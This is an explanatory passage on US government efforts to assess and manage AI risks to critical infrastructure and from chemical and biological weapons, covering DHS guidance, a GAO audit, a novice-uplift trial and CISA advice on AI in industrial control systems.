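For high-risk tools and services, the office raised the possibility of "Know Your Customer" requirements, a term from banking for the rule that banks must establish who their clients are. A company that sells specialized materials or runs a cloud lab would check that a customer is real and has a plausible reason for the order. Such checks can stop an attacker whatever AI model he used, including a foreign model or one running on his own computer. But a refused customer can try another supplier, so the checks work only if every supplier applies them carefully.

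The office also suggested that biological laboratories appoint a responsible official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", the point where a design on a computer becomes a physical product. A researcher in a hurry may order an AI-generated design that looks routine without asking what else it could do. The official would be responsible for asking, but would achieve little without the authority to stop the work.

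The office also recommended that government agencies agree on what information about AI and weapons to classify, include AI in their intelligence sharing with states and cities, and write AI risks into the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy. None of the recommendations were binding. A DHS spokesperson told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to put them into practice through existing coordination groups, and would add AI to its own threat assessments and purchasing plans, according to Defense One.

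### Where the report meets the three categories

DHS announced its infrastructure guidelines and its CBRN report together. The guidelines classify events by the role AI played and whether there was an attacker, and they are written for operators who have to keep a service running. The CBRN report classifies threats by weapon and by the step that AI makes easier. Its advice is mainly for AI developers, laboratories and federal agencies, who can act long before anyone chooses a target.

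| Event | Infrastructure categories | CBRN report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to plan a chemical attack on a subway | Attack using AI | Misuse, at the planning step |
| The same person plans to attack a private party | Outside the scheme | Misuse, at the planning step |
| A thief copies the weights of a biological model from a university | Outside the scheme, unless the model supports infrastructure | Loss of model weights |
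| A researcher accidentally makes something dangerous with AI's help | Outside the scheme, unless infrastructure is harmed | Unintentional outcome, a case for safe harbor reporting |
| A hospital's AI overlooks the first cases of an outbreak | Failure in design and implementation | Weakness in a defensive use |

These classifications are an interpretation, since DHS did not publish a guide to using the two schemes together. The schemes overlap most clearly when a weapon's target is infrastructure. A subway operator can improve ventilation, install detectors and practice evacuations, but has no influence over how a company releases a biological model. The model's developer may be able to refuse a dangerous request without learning that a subway was the target.

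Unintentional harm fits the comparison least well. An accident in a research laboratory resembles a failure in design and implementation because nobody intended it, but the AI may have worked as its developer intended, and a person may have made a mistake in using its answer. Both documents sensibly assign the problem to a responsible person, though that person would learn little from either category system about what went wrong.

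DHS also expected its AI Safety and Security Board, the advisory group the executive order had created, to help spread good practice under both schemes. The board would have given infrastructure companies and AI developers one place to compare the risks.

### A trial with 153 novices

The office held that AI widened access to knowledge but left laboratory work as a hurdle. The best direct test of that view so far is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to get help with laboratory tasks from language models or to rely on the internet without them. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more capable or more determined.

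On the main measure, completion of the core tasks, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%). The AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The result supports the office on the difficulty of laboratory work, since about 94% of the novices failed whether or not they had AI. It is much weaker evidence about the size of AI's effect, because so few novices succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from AI lowering the completion rate by 9 percentage points to AI raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. It is fair to conclude that AI had no large effect on novices, but not that it had no effect.

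The novices also used models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological threshold

Developers have continued to assess newer models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a safety document published in June 2026, concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Uplift* is the additional ability a person gains from the model. Anthropic nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies set such capability thresholds in advance to determine when they need stronger protection.

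This assessment makes it hard to keep believing that AI makes no difference, as Callahan believed of the 2024 models. It is compatible with the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners, who struggle with the physical work, while Anthropic was describing groups with money and presumably some expertise. For such a group, the laboratory work may be the easier part, and a model that saves months of reading or suggests a way around a problem could be valuable. The office's description of AI as lowering the barrier to entry fits beginners better than well-funded teams, which could already start the work and would use AI to speed it up.

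Anthropic's judgment is limited as evidence because the company was assessing its own product, and a finding that a threshold had been crossed would have been costly. But a company has little commercial reason to announce that its model could significantly help an attacker, so that part of the statement should be taken seriously. Outsiders cannot easily check either part because the full details of such tests would be sensitive.

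Neither source shows whether a 2026 model would help a novice finish the laboratory work, or whether a cloud lab would change the answer. The trial concerned biology, so it says little about chemical weapons. Both sources concerned general language models more than specialized design tools. An attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid attention and deliver a weapon, and a laboratory exercise measures none of these steps. The two findings suggest that a single threshold for "dangerous" AI is too crude, since the same model may be nearly useless to one person and a significant help to another.

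### What happened to the recommendations

Callahan expected the advice to reach developers mainly through the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department that was hiring specialists in chemical and biological threats. In July 2024, her staff were still writing an implementation plan. That August, the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test new models before and after release. This was the closest the government came to the recommended third-party testing, but the agreements did not cover other companies.

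After President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, still called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for the renamed center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. These proposals closely resemble the customer checks and testing that the CWMD Office had recommended. Others had also advocated such measures, so the resemblance does not show that the report led to the proposals.

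Less is documented about the remaining recommendations. Developers publish assessments of chemical and biological risk, as Anthropic's system card shows, but each company still defines its own thresholds, the inconsistency Callahan objected to in 2024. Safe harbor from prosecution would probably have needed legislation, and national criteria for excluding sensitive data would have needed the agreement among agencies that the office was trying to build.

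The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that up to 30 White House experts worked on biological security under Biden, and that at times under Trump nobody worked on it exclusively. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and cited the AI plan. More recently, OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to a source with knowledge of the meetings. Such briefings inform officials but leave the government dependent on what a company chooses to tell it.

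### The end of the CWMD Office

The administration proposed dismantling the office in its fiscal 2026 budget request. Callahan, who had left government, argued against closing it in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, an opinion article in The Hill. She wrote that the office cost less than 1% of the DHS budget and that much of its value lay in relationships. In Seattle, for example, public health and public safety leaders had met regularly only through the committees that oversaw its biological detection program. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports 1,020 operations, training sessions and other events in the office's last full year, and a biological detection network in 32 metropolitan areas.

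Congress sided with the administration. Coyle (2026) reported in a May blog post, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, that the office no longer existed and that its staff, money and duties had gone to other parts of DHS. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that section 513 of the department's spending act, Public Law 119-86, lets DHS dismantle the office completely despite the usual ban on reorganizing the department. The act gives the office no money of its own. According to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), the House passed the act on April 30, 2026, ending a shutdown of the department that had begun in February.

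The Senate's text of the act gives formal effect to the explanatory statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. The statement divides about $375 million as follows.

| New home | Millions of dollars | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 216.7 | Training and exercises, biological support, help for cities in detecting nuclear material |
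| Office of the Secretary | 57.2 | Assessment of CBRN risks, planning of detection systems, national biosurveillance center |
| Science and Technology Directorate | 54.4 | Research, forensics, new detection equipment |
| Customs and Border Protection | 42.1 | Radiation monitors at ports and borders |
| Coast Guard, Secret Service and Transportation Security Administration | 4.6 | Portable detectors |

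Some of these moves make sense. Coyle points out that customs officers already used the radiation monitors and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency already ran much of the department's training. He was more worried that the work would lose influence, because the law had put an assistant secretary in charge of the office, whereas the explanatory statement calls for a senior civil servant to coordinate the dispersed work. Coyle urged Congress to rewrite the law, which still provided for the old arrangement.

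The committee told the Secretary to explain within 90 days how DHS would avoid any "degradation" of the office's former functions. The division of the money does not list AI separately. The CWMD Office had promised in 2024 to include AI in its risk assessment work, so AI most naturally belongs with that work, which went to the department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans. But writing the report had also required people who could question AI developers about chemistry and biology and then persuade other agencies to agree on an answer, and funding risk assessment does not guarantee that anyone will keep doing this.

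The department is still working on biological threats. In September 2026 its Science and Technology Directorate announced plans for "large investments" in biosurveillance, including new test sites, partnerships with industry and staff to lead the work (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). Officials said they had to rethink how they detect biological agents because of emerging technologies (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Better detection would help after someone had released an agent, whereas most of the 2024 recommendations were meant to stop that person several steps earlier.

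## Assigning duties and measuring risk, November 2024 to July 2026

DHS wrote its April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure operators. It told them to agree with their AI vendors on who would take which precautions, but a small utility has little power to make a large AI company test a product more thoroughly. On November 14, 2024, DHS published advice for the vendors as well, in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The DHS Framework, which is voluntary, assigns duties to five groups:

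- cloud and compute providers, which rent out the computers that AI runs on
- AI developers
- owners and operators of infrastructure
- civil society, which includes universities, labor unions and consumer groups
- the public sector

### The AI Safety and Security Board

DHS developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory group that Executive Order 14110 had called for. *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) made the Secretary of Homeland Security the board's non-voting chair, with the power to appoint up to 35 other members for two-year terms and dismiss them at any time. The Secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the sensitive subject. That law normally requires such groups to meet in public and open their records, so outsiders cannot easily trace how the members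 reached their recommendations.

The board's first members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, according to Shepardson's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had chosen leaders from all five groups. The board found that each group needed its own clear guidance, according to Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

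The companies that were supposed to carry out the duties helped to write them. They knew what was practical and had some reason to follow advice they had shaped, but they also had an interest in keeping the duties light. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that developers should identify AI-generated content where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", a condition that a developer can interpret in its own favor.

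The board's membership was disputed from the start. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation on Homeland Security AI* describes a board of 22 people and criticism that none of them represented open-source developers. Their absence may have affected the framework, whose duties for developers include controlling access to models and monitoring them for hostile use. A developer can do neither once anyone can download the model and run it privately.

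### What DHS wanted from each group

DHS grouped the duties into five areas: securing the environment where AI runs, designing models and systems responsibly, managing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects. The table draws on summaries by the law firms Morrison Foerster and Baker McKenzie.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers; control access to data centers and systems; keep customers' data confidential and available; watch for unusual activity |
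| AI developers | Build in security from the start; test for bias, failures and vulnerabilities; limit access to models according to risk; support independent assessments |
| Owners and operators | Buy AI responsibly; evaluate each use; keep human oversight and backup systems; train staff; test regularly and after incidents; share performance data |
| Civil society | Help to develop standards; do research; educate policymakers and the public; suggest infrastructure cases for standards on adversarial testing |
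| Public sector | Deliver essential services; fund or enable basic research; support safe adoption; advance standards through law and regulation; develop oversight |

Suppose the hypothetical water utility rents its pump-scheduling model from a developer, which runs it in a cloud company's data center. Under these duties, the developer should test the model on unusual demand before renting it out and tell the utility where it fails. The utility should decide whether the model suits a town that has droughts, and keep an operator ready to take over. The cloud company should notice if someone without authorization opens the archive of sensor readings.

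After a drought has nearly emptied the tank, the utility should test the model again and send the results to the developer. This usefully adds to the April 2024 advice, because a utility sees only its own incident, while the developer can compare reports from all its customers and warn those that have not yet had a drought.

Operators also share responsibility for attacks using AI with the developers of the models. If a criminal writes phishing emails with a commercial language model, the utility can only train its staff and secure its accounts. The model's developer can look for suspicious use across thousands of accounts and close the criminal's account. DHS gave developers that duty even though they may have no contract with the targeted utility.

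Some duties overlap, however. The developer should validate how customers use its system, and the operator should evaluate the same use. This adds protection if both checks take place, but either party may skip its own because it relies on the other's knowledge of the tank or the model. A voluntary document cannot settle who pays when both are wrong, so the utility still needs a contract that does.

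The duties of civil society are even harder to enforce or measure. A university that publishes no research on AI in water systems breaks no commitment, and nobody could say how much research would be enough. DHS included advancing standards through law and regulation among the public sector's duties. Yet Mayorkas told reporters that wide adoption of the framework might help to delay or prevent premature regulation, which could "suffocate our inventiveness". A voluntary scheme can prepare for binding rules by showing which duties are workable, or it can serve as an argument against such rules. Mayorkas evidently hoped for the second effect, at least in the short term.

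The European Union's binding AI Act classifies some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Morrison Foerster explains that these systems need risk controls, traceable results and human oversight before they go on the market. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026.

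### Three categories and four levels of harm

DHS kept CISA's three categories in the framework and added four levels, which Baker McKenzie describes as an order of priority based on the scale and severity of possible harm.

- **Asset-level risk** affects one operator or its direct supplier, and usually a local population.
- **Sector risk** affects many assets in one sector, for example when AI fails at energy or water utilities.
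- **Systemic and cross-sector risk** spreads between sectors, as when an AI-enabled cyberattack disrupts information technology that other services need.
- **Nationally significant risk** includes widespread harm to safety or rights, and significant help with the development or use of conventional or CBRN weapons.

The categories describe the cause of an event, and the levels describe its extent. If the pump-scheduling model fails in a drought at one utility, the event is a failure in design and implementation at the asset level. If 300 utilities in a dry region use the same model, the cause is the same but the failure reaches the sector level. A modest fault in a popular product may therefore deserve more federal attention than a serious fault in a rare one.

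The highest level also put CBRN weapons and infrastructure failures on a single scale, which the two DHS documents of April 2024 had not done. Environmental damage from the growing use of AI, listed at the cross-sector level, fits the three categories less well, because a data center can strain a town's water or electricity supply even when its AI works as intended and there is no attack.

CISA officials acknowledged to GAO that the framework addressed an event's level of impact but not its likelihood. An operator who ranked risks only by the framework's four levels would put every sector-wide event above every local one, even when the sector-wide event was improbable and the local one frequent. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody can estimate probabilities, because it directs attention to the largest disasters, but it is a poor way to divide a budget.

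### GAO's audit of the 17 assessments

Missing likelihoods had already weakened the federal government's own risk assessments. On December 18, 2024, GAO published its audit of the 17 assessments that nine agencies had sent to DHS that January. The auditors judged each assessment against six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk, and they checked their choice of activities with experts, including some at DHS. They counted an activity as fully addressed if the assessment contained all of its elements, and as partly addressed if the assessment contained at least one but not all.

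| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

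GAO found that none of the 17 assessments fully identified risks. Most agencies had described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one assessment gave the likelihood of its risks, and that one must have lacked some other element. Without both likelihood and impact, the agencies could not work out a level of risk.

The high scores also need careful reading, because an agency could earn full marks for identifying ways to reduce risk by documenting some, whether or not they would work. One assessment listed testing, backup systems and a switch to shut down compromised AI. Another recommended tracking the data that feed into a model. These ideas are sensible, but a utility couldn't use a list of them to decide which to buy first.

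GAO gave two examples of agencies that failed to match measures to risks. One agency wrote that multiple strategies existed to keep networks reliable when AI helps to run them, but named none. Another listed measures against attacks using AI without linking them to specific risks. The second agency had in effect treated attacks using AI as a single risk, although the category includes both phishing and drones, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about the other.

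GAO did not name the agencies or sectors behind its findings because the assessments might contain sensitive information. This protects details that an attacker could use, but a hospital or power company cannot learn from the audit how well its sector did. The public also cannot tell which agency estimated likelihood, or how.

### Why the agencies fell short

The agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that data on uses and risks were scarce. GAO also cited incomplete guidance from DHS. The 2023 guidance and template did not cover likelihood, the level of risk, or how to match measures to risks.

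The pattern of scores supports GAO's explanation. Nearly every agency completed the template's sections on the method, the uses of AI and the ways to reduce risk, but the agencies did badly on the three elements that the template left out. If a shortage of time or data had been the only cause, different agencies would probably have failed on different activities.

Scarce data are a weaker reason for failing to match measures to risks than for not knowing how often attackers will poison a model, because matching requires no statistics. An analyst can write that a manual override limits the damage from a bad demand forecast without knowing how often bad forecasts happen. GAO suggested that the agencies had trouble with this step partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. That would explain why they could not say which measures should come first, but not why ten of the 17 assessments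 failed to connect any measure to any risk.

### What the missing number changes

Suppose the water utility faces two risks. Its scheduling model may empty the tank during a drought, which would cause $2 million in damage and emergency costs. The manager estimates a 10% chance of this each year. She also worries about an AI-assisted attack that would cost $50 million, but has no estimate of its likelihood.

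The average yearly cost of the model's failure is

0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000.

If *p* is the yearly chance of the attack, the attack costs more on average when

*p* × $50,000,000 > $200,000,

which means *p* > 0.004, or 0.4%. That is one attack in 250 years.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Average yearly cost of the attack | Larger risk by average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | Model failure |
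| 0.4% | $200,000 | Equal |
| 1% | $500,000 | Attack |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | Attack |

The attack is 25 times as costly in every row, and both events stay in the same DHS categories. To decide which one to work on first, the manager also needs to know whether the chance is nearer to 0.1% or to 1%, which the categories don't show.

She also needs to know what each precaution would achieve. Suppose she can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. A better manual override would halve the average cost of the model's failure and so save $100,000 a year. New network monitoring would reduce the chance of the attack by a quarter. It saves more than the override only if

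0.25 × *p* × $50,000,000 > $100,000,

or *p* > 0.8%. The attack can therefore be the larger risk, at a yearly chance of 0.6%, while the override is still the better purchase. This is why GAO wanted the agencies to match measures to risks as well as to rank the risks.

An average doesn't distinguish a loss the utility can absorb from one that would bankrupt it. If $50 million is more than the utility has, the manager may reasonably protect against the attack even if its chance is well below 0.4%. But she still needs some estimate of that chance, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify spending the whole budget on any imaginable disaster.

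### How far scarce data excuse the gap

The attack in the example shows how serious the shortage of historical data is. Suppose 100 similar utilities have each operated for five years without such an attack, for a total of 500 utility-years. If each utility's yearly chance of an attack were 0.6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The data therefore cannot rule out a yearly chance above the 0.4% threshold at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling that out would take about 750 utility-years without an attack.

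Even those figures depend on the assumptions that the utilities are alike, that somebody would have noticed and reported an attack, and that the chance stays the same from year to year. The last assumption is especially doubtful because a record that ended in 2024 would not include the AI-assisted intrusions that US agencies reported in 2026.

Some other likelihoods are easier to estimate because, although AI is new, the event that makes it fail has happened before. If the manager finds from weather records that a severe drought has struck the town once every eight years, the yearly chance is 12.5%. She can then run the model on simulated droughts. If it empties the tank in 80% of them, the yearly chance of failure is 0.125 × 0.80, or the 10% in the example. Climate change may make old weather records less reliable, but they are much better than no estimate.

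When there are no records or simulations, a range of estimates can be enough to rank risks. If several specialists agree that the attack has a yearly chance of between 1% and 5%, its average cost is between $500,000 and $2.5 million a year, and it outranks the model's failure even at the low end. If their range is 0.1% to 2%, either risk could rank higher, and the manager knows that better information about the attack would be worth paying for. Specialists can be wrong, so an assessment should give the basis for each range and the date by which somebody should revise it.

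The agencies' complaint about data therefore justifies rough estimates of likelihood, but not leaving it out. A federal agency is also better placed than any single utility to make these estimates, because it can combine reports from hundreds of operators, ask intelligence agencies what attackers are trying to do, and publish the resulting range.

### The August 2024 template

CISA had begun to repair the process before GAO finished its audit. It briefed the agencies in May 2024 on the next round of assessments, held two workshops in July, and issued a new template in August. According to GAO, the template included:

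- the three risk categories
- definitions of specific threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and possible precautions
- consequences for each sector and risks that cross sectors
- a match between precautions and specific uses of AI
- numerical aspects of risk, such as percentages or rankings

This would have corrected many of the problems in the first round, especially the failure to connect precautions to specific risks. But GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. Percentages and rankings help only if it is clear what they measure. If one agency ranked its risks by the damage they would do and another by how much they worried its officials, CISA could not combine the two lists.

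CISA planned another workshop and more guidance for November 2024, but committed to including only the sectors it leads. Other agencies lead the energy, finance, healthcare and water sectors. GAO therefore recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the result with every sector risk management agency.

DHS agreed and promised further guidance on identifying risks, reducing them and evaluating their level, which it expected to complete by March 31, 2025. The Department of Defense also agreed with the report, and GAO recorded no objection from the other seven agencies. DHS expected the August template to help the agencies complete their second round of assessments by the end of January 2025.

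The second assessments were due two months before the guidance meant to correct them, so even if DHS had kept to its timetable, agencies could not have applied the full correction until the third round, in early 2026.

### The end of the executive order and the board

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the requirement that agencies assess AI risk every year. The second assessments were due nine days later. The administration's own order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on January 31.

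There seems to be no public record of whether the agencies completed the January 2025 assessments. GAO's later note on its recommendation does not mention any. Some agencies probably had drafts, since they had been working toward the deadline for months. The lack of published assessments is weak evidence of whether they were completed, because outsiders know about the first round mainly from GAO's audit and the summary in the DHS guidelines.

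Also on January 20, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) lists the AI Safety and Security Board among those committees. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, that accepted that every president may choose advisers but called the sudden dismissals "brash and shortsighted". The letter urged her to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements.

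DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) instead ended the board on March 7, less than 11 months after the department had announced its creation. The notice cited a presidential order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to AI. It also ended the older Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the framework for confidential talks between officials and companies, so operators and AI developers lost both forums in the same week.

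The DHS Framework had depended on the board for its text, and Mayorkas had also expected members to apply the framework's duties in their own organizations and persuade others to follow. They had only 67 days to do so between its publication and their dismissal. DHS had also intended the framework as a living document, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), and the board was the obvious group to revise it. Baker McKenzie had predicted in late 2024 that the framework was more likely to survive than the board, because industry had contributed so much to it. Companies can still use it, but it is hard to establish whether many do, because DHS did not require them to report.

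### The pause of National Security Memorandum 22

DHS might still have updated the assessments under National Security Memorandum 22, the April 2024 policy on protecting infrastructure. The memorandum started a regular cycle in which sector agencies would assess their risks and DHS would combine the results. CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* says the cycle would culminate in a 2025 national plan, replacing the one from 2013. The Secretary had a year to produce the plan and would then renew it every two years (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In June 2024, DHS told the agencies to include AI among the risks they managed.

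In March 2025, about a month before the national plan was due, President Trump issued Executive Order 14239, which called for state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness and required a review of federal infrastructure policy. DHS told GAO that the government paused the memorandum during this review, and that nobody can develop sector risk assessments until the review ends. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents required by the order were still not available.

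The pause is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay. If states take over much of the work, a template written for federal agencies may need a different author, reader and data. Officials could waste months on a form that the new policy makes obsolete.

It is less convincing as a full explanation. GAO asked DHS to improve its guidance, and an instruction to estimate likelihood would be useful no matter who carries out the assessments. In a 2021 law, Congress had also given the sector agencies a general duty to assess risks, and neither the revocation of Executive Order 14110 nor the review repealed it. The law sets no annual deadline for AI, so it doesn't replace what the order required, but it suggests that the obstacle is mainly a policy choice.

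In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS expected to complete the work by March 31, 2027, two years after its original target date. CISA has said it will approach the sector agencies again "as appropriate" once it receives instructions from the review. In its CISA 2030 strategy, the agency promises to support White House work on a National Risk Register, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. It is unclear whether the register will include estimates for AI.

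Any assessments based on the guidance would come after its 2027 date. If the agencies again had 90 days, they would finish at the end of June 2027, almost three and a half years after the first round. That round described AI as officials knew it in January 2024, before attackers had automated most of an intrusion and before operators had to decide how much access to give an AI agent.

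## Later guidance on industrial control systems and AI agents

While the sector assessments stalled, CISA and its foreign partners kept publishing advice about AI. Each new document dealt with something an operator might have to protect or install, such as training data, AI in a control room, or an AI agent. The agencies did not organize this advice by the three categories of 2024.

In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, issued the narrowest of these documents jointly with US agencies. It is written for organizations that use AI in their daily work, including infrastructure operators, and mainly addresses data poisoning, which DHS counts among attacks targeting AI systems.

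### AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators who want to use machine learning, language models or AI agents in the systems that run physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on December 3, 2025. The American Hospital Association (2025) told hospitals that the guidance could help them with AI in energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

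The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand how AI can fail and train their staff to deal with it. They should check that AI suits the job better than an established technology. They should make named people responsible for the system and test it away from live equipment before using it. They should build in human oversight and make sure the AI can fail safely.

The agencies show how an operator might decide whether to use AI by describing a fictional organization that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The organization sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. Managers then have clear grounds for rejecting a product that falls short. But the only risk named in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the more dangerous possibility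 that a generator breaks down without warning while everyone relies on the model.

The agencies also list ten risks of AI in operational technology, with the possible effects of each and the advice that addresses it. One is cyberattack, including manipulated data and prompt injection, which corresponds to attacks targeting AI systems. The other nine mostly fall under failures in design and implementation:

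- poor data
- drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data
- decisions that nobody can explain
- alarm errors that distract operators
- difficulty in complying with regulations
- dependence on AI
- incompatibility with existing equipment
- added complexity
- unreliable or fabricated answers

This guidance splits the broadest DHS category into problems that a manager can assign to particular people. It also connects every risk to some precautions, whereas ten of the 17 federal assessments in 2024 connected none of their risks to precautions. But the agencies don't estimate probabilities or rank the risks, so a utility still has to work out which of the ten matter most.

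The agencies say little about attacks that use AI. They define AI risk as harm that comes from integrating AI into a system, which excludes an AI-assisted phishing campaign against a utility that has no AI. They leave the misuse of AI to NIST's framework and mention only in passing that AI-enabled attacks will increase.

### Why a control room differs from an office

The agencies place uses of AI on the *Purdue model*, a common way of arranging a plant's computers in levels, from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

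| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Source of data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that work on documents or exported data |

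Operators typically use predictive models on levels 0 to 3 and language models on levels 4 and 5. The agencies want to keep language models away from the equipment because developers usually build some randomness into them, so they can give different answers to the same question. They can also fabricate plausible information, and engineers often can't trace how they reached a result. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

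The consequences of a language model's errors depend on where it is used. If a model that gives an acceptable answer 99.9% of the time drafted 20 letters a day for a utility's billing office, it would produce a bad one about every 50 working days, and a clerk could catch it before it went out. If the same model set a chlorine dose every minute, it would get one or two of its 1,440 daily decisions wrong, and treated water might leave the plant before anyone noticed.

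An industrial controller may also need an answer within a fraction of a second, and a model that runs in a distant data center may be too slow. Old equipment often lacks standard data formats. International technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems, and an AI product may not meet the safety certification that a plant requires.

The agencies distinguish *safety*, the prevention of physical harm, from *security*, the protection of information and computer systems. A secure chlorine controller can still poison people if its model is wrong. This distinction corrects a weakness in federal risk terminology, which defined impact in terms of stolen, altered or unavailable information.

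### Human oversight and fallback

AI systems that can act need more supervision than those that only advise. A model that only reads data and recommends maintenance can fit into the plant's usual process for approving changes, with an engineer reviewing each recommendation. The agencies are much more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise limiting such control unless a human is involved, and using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to prompt a person to step in.

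Operators can supervise an AI system only if they can still do the job without it. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one, because that ratio determines whether people will keep responding to alarms.

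If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the performance and safety thresholds for this switch in advance, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The October 2026 guidance on token use repeats the advice to keep manual methods ready.

The manager has to choose a threshold that allows for the time people and pumps need, as well as the amount of water she wants to protect. In the earlier drought example, the town draws 380,000 gallons an hour from its tank, the pumps can return 250,000, and the utility wants 500,000 gallons left at 10 p.m. for fires. A threshold of 600,000 gallons is too low, because the tank reaches that level at about 8:40 and, even if the pumps start immediately, only about 430,000 gallons remain at 10. With a threshold of 800,000, the pumps start at about 8:10 and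 560,000 gallons remain. If it takes half an hour to reach an operator, that figure drops to about 440,000, which is below the target.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent connection back into the plant. An intruder who takes over the model then can't use it to reach the pumps. This design works well for forecasts and maintenance advice, but not for AI that adjusts equipment itself.

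Operators may also acquire AI without asking for it, because some vendors now build it into industrial devices. The agencies advise operators to demand contracts that require the vendor to give details of these features, notify them if the AI is found to give improper advice, and let them switch it off. A large power company can probably obtain such terms, but a town of 5,000 people may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or buy an older model without AI.

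Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director since February 2026, said that operators would need "really tough conversations" about how much control to give automated systems, according to ThreatBeat's *CISA executive warns OT sector AI lowers barriers to entry for cyberattacks*.

### Five kinds of agent risk

AI agents make these conversations harder because they choose their own steps. On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with CISA, the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

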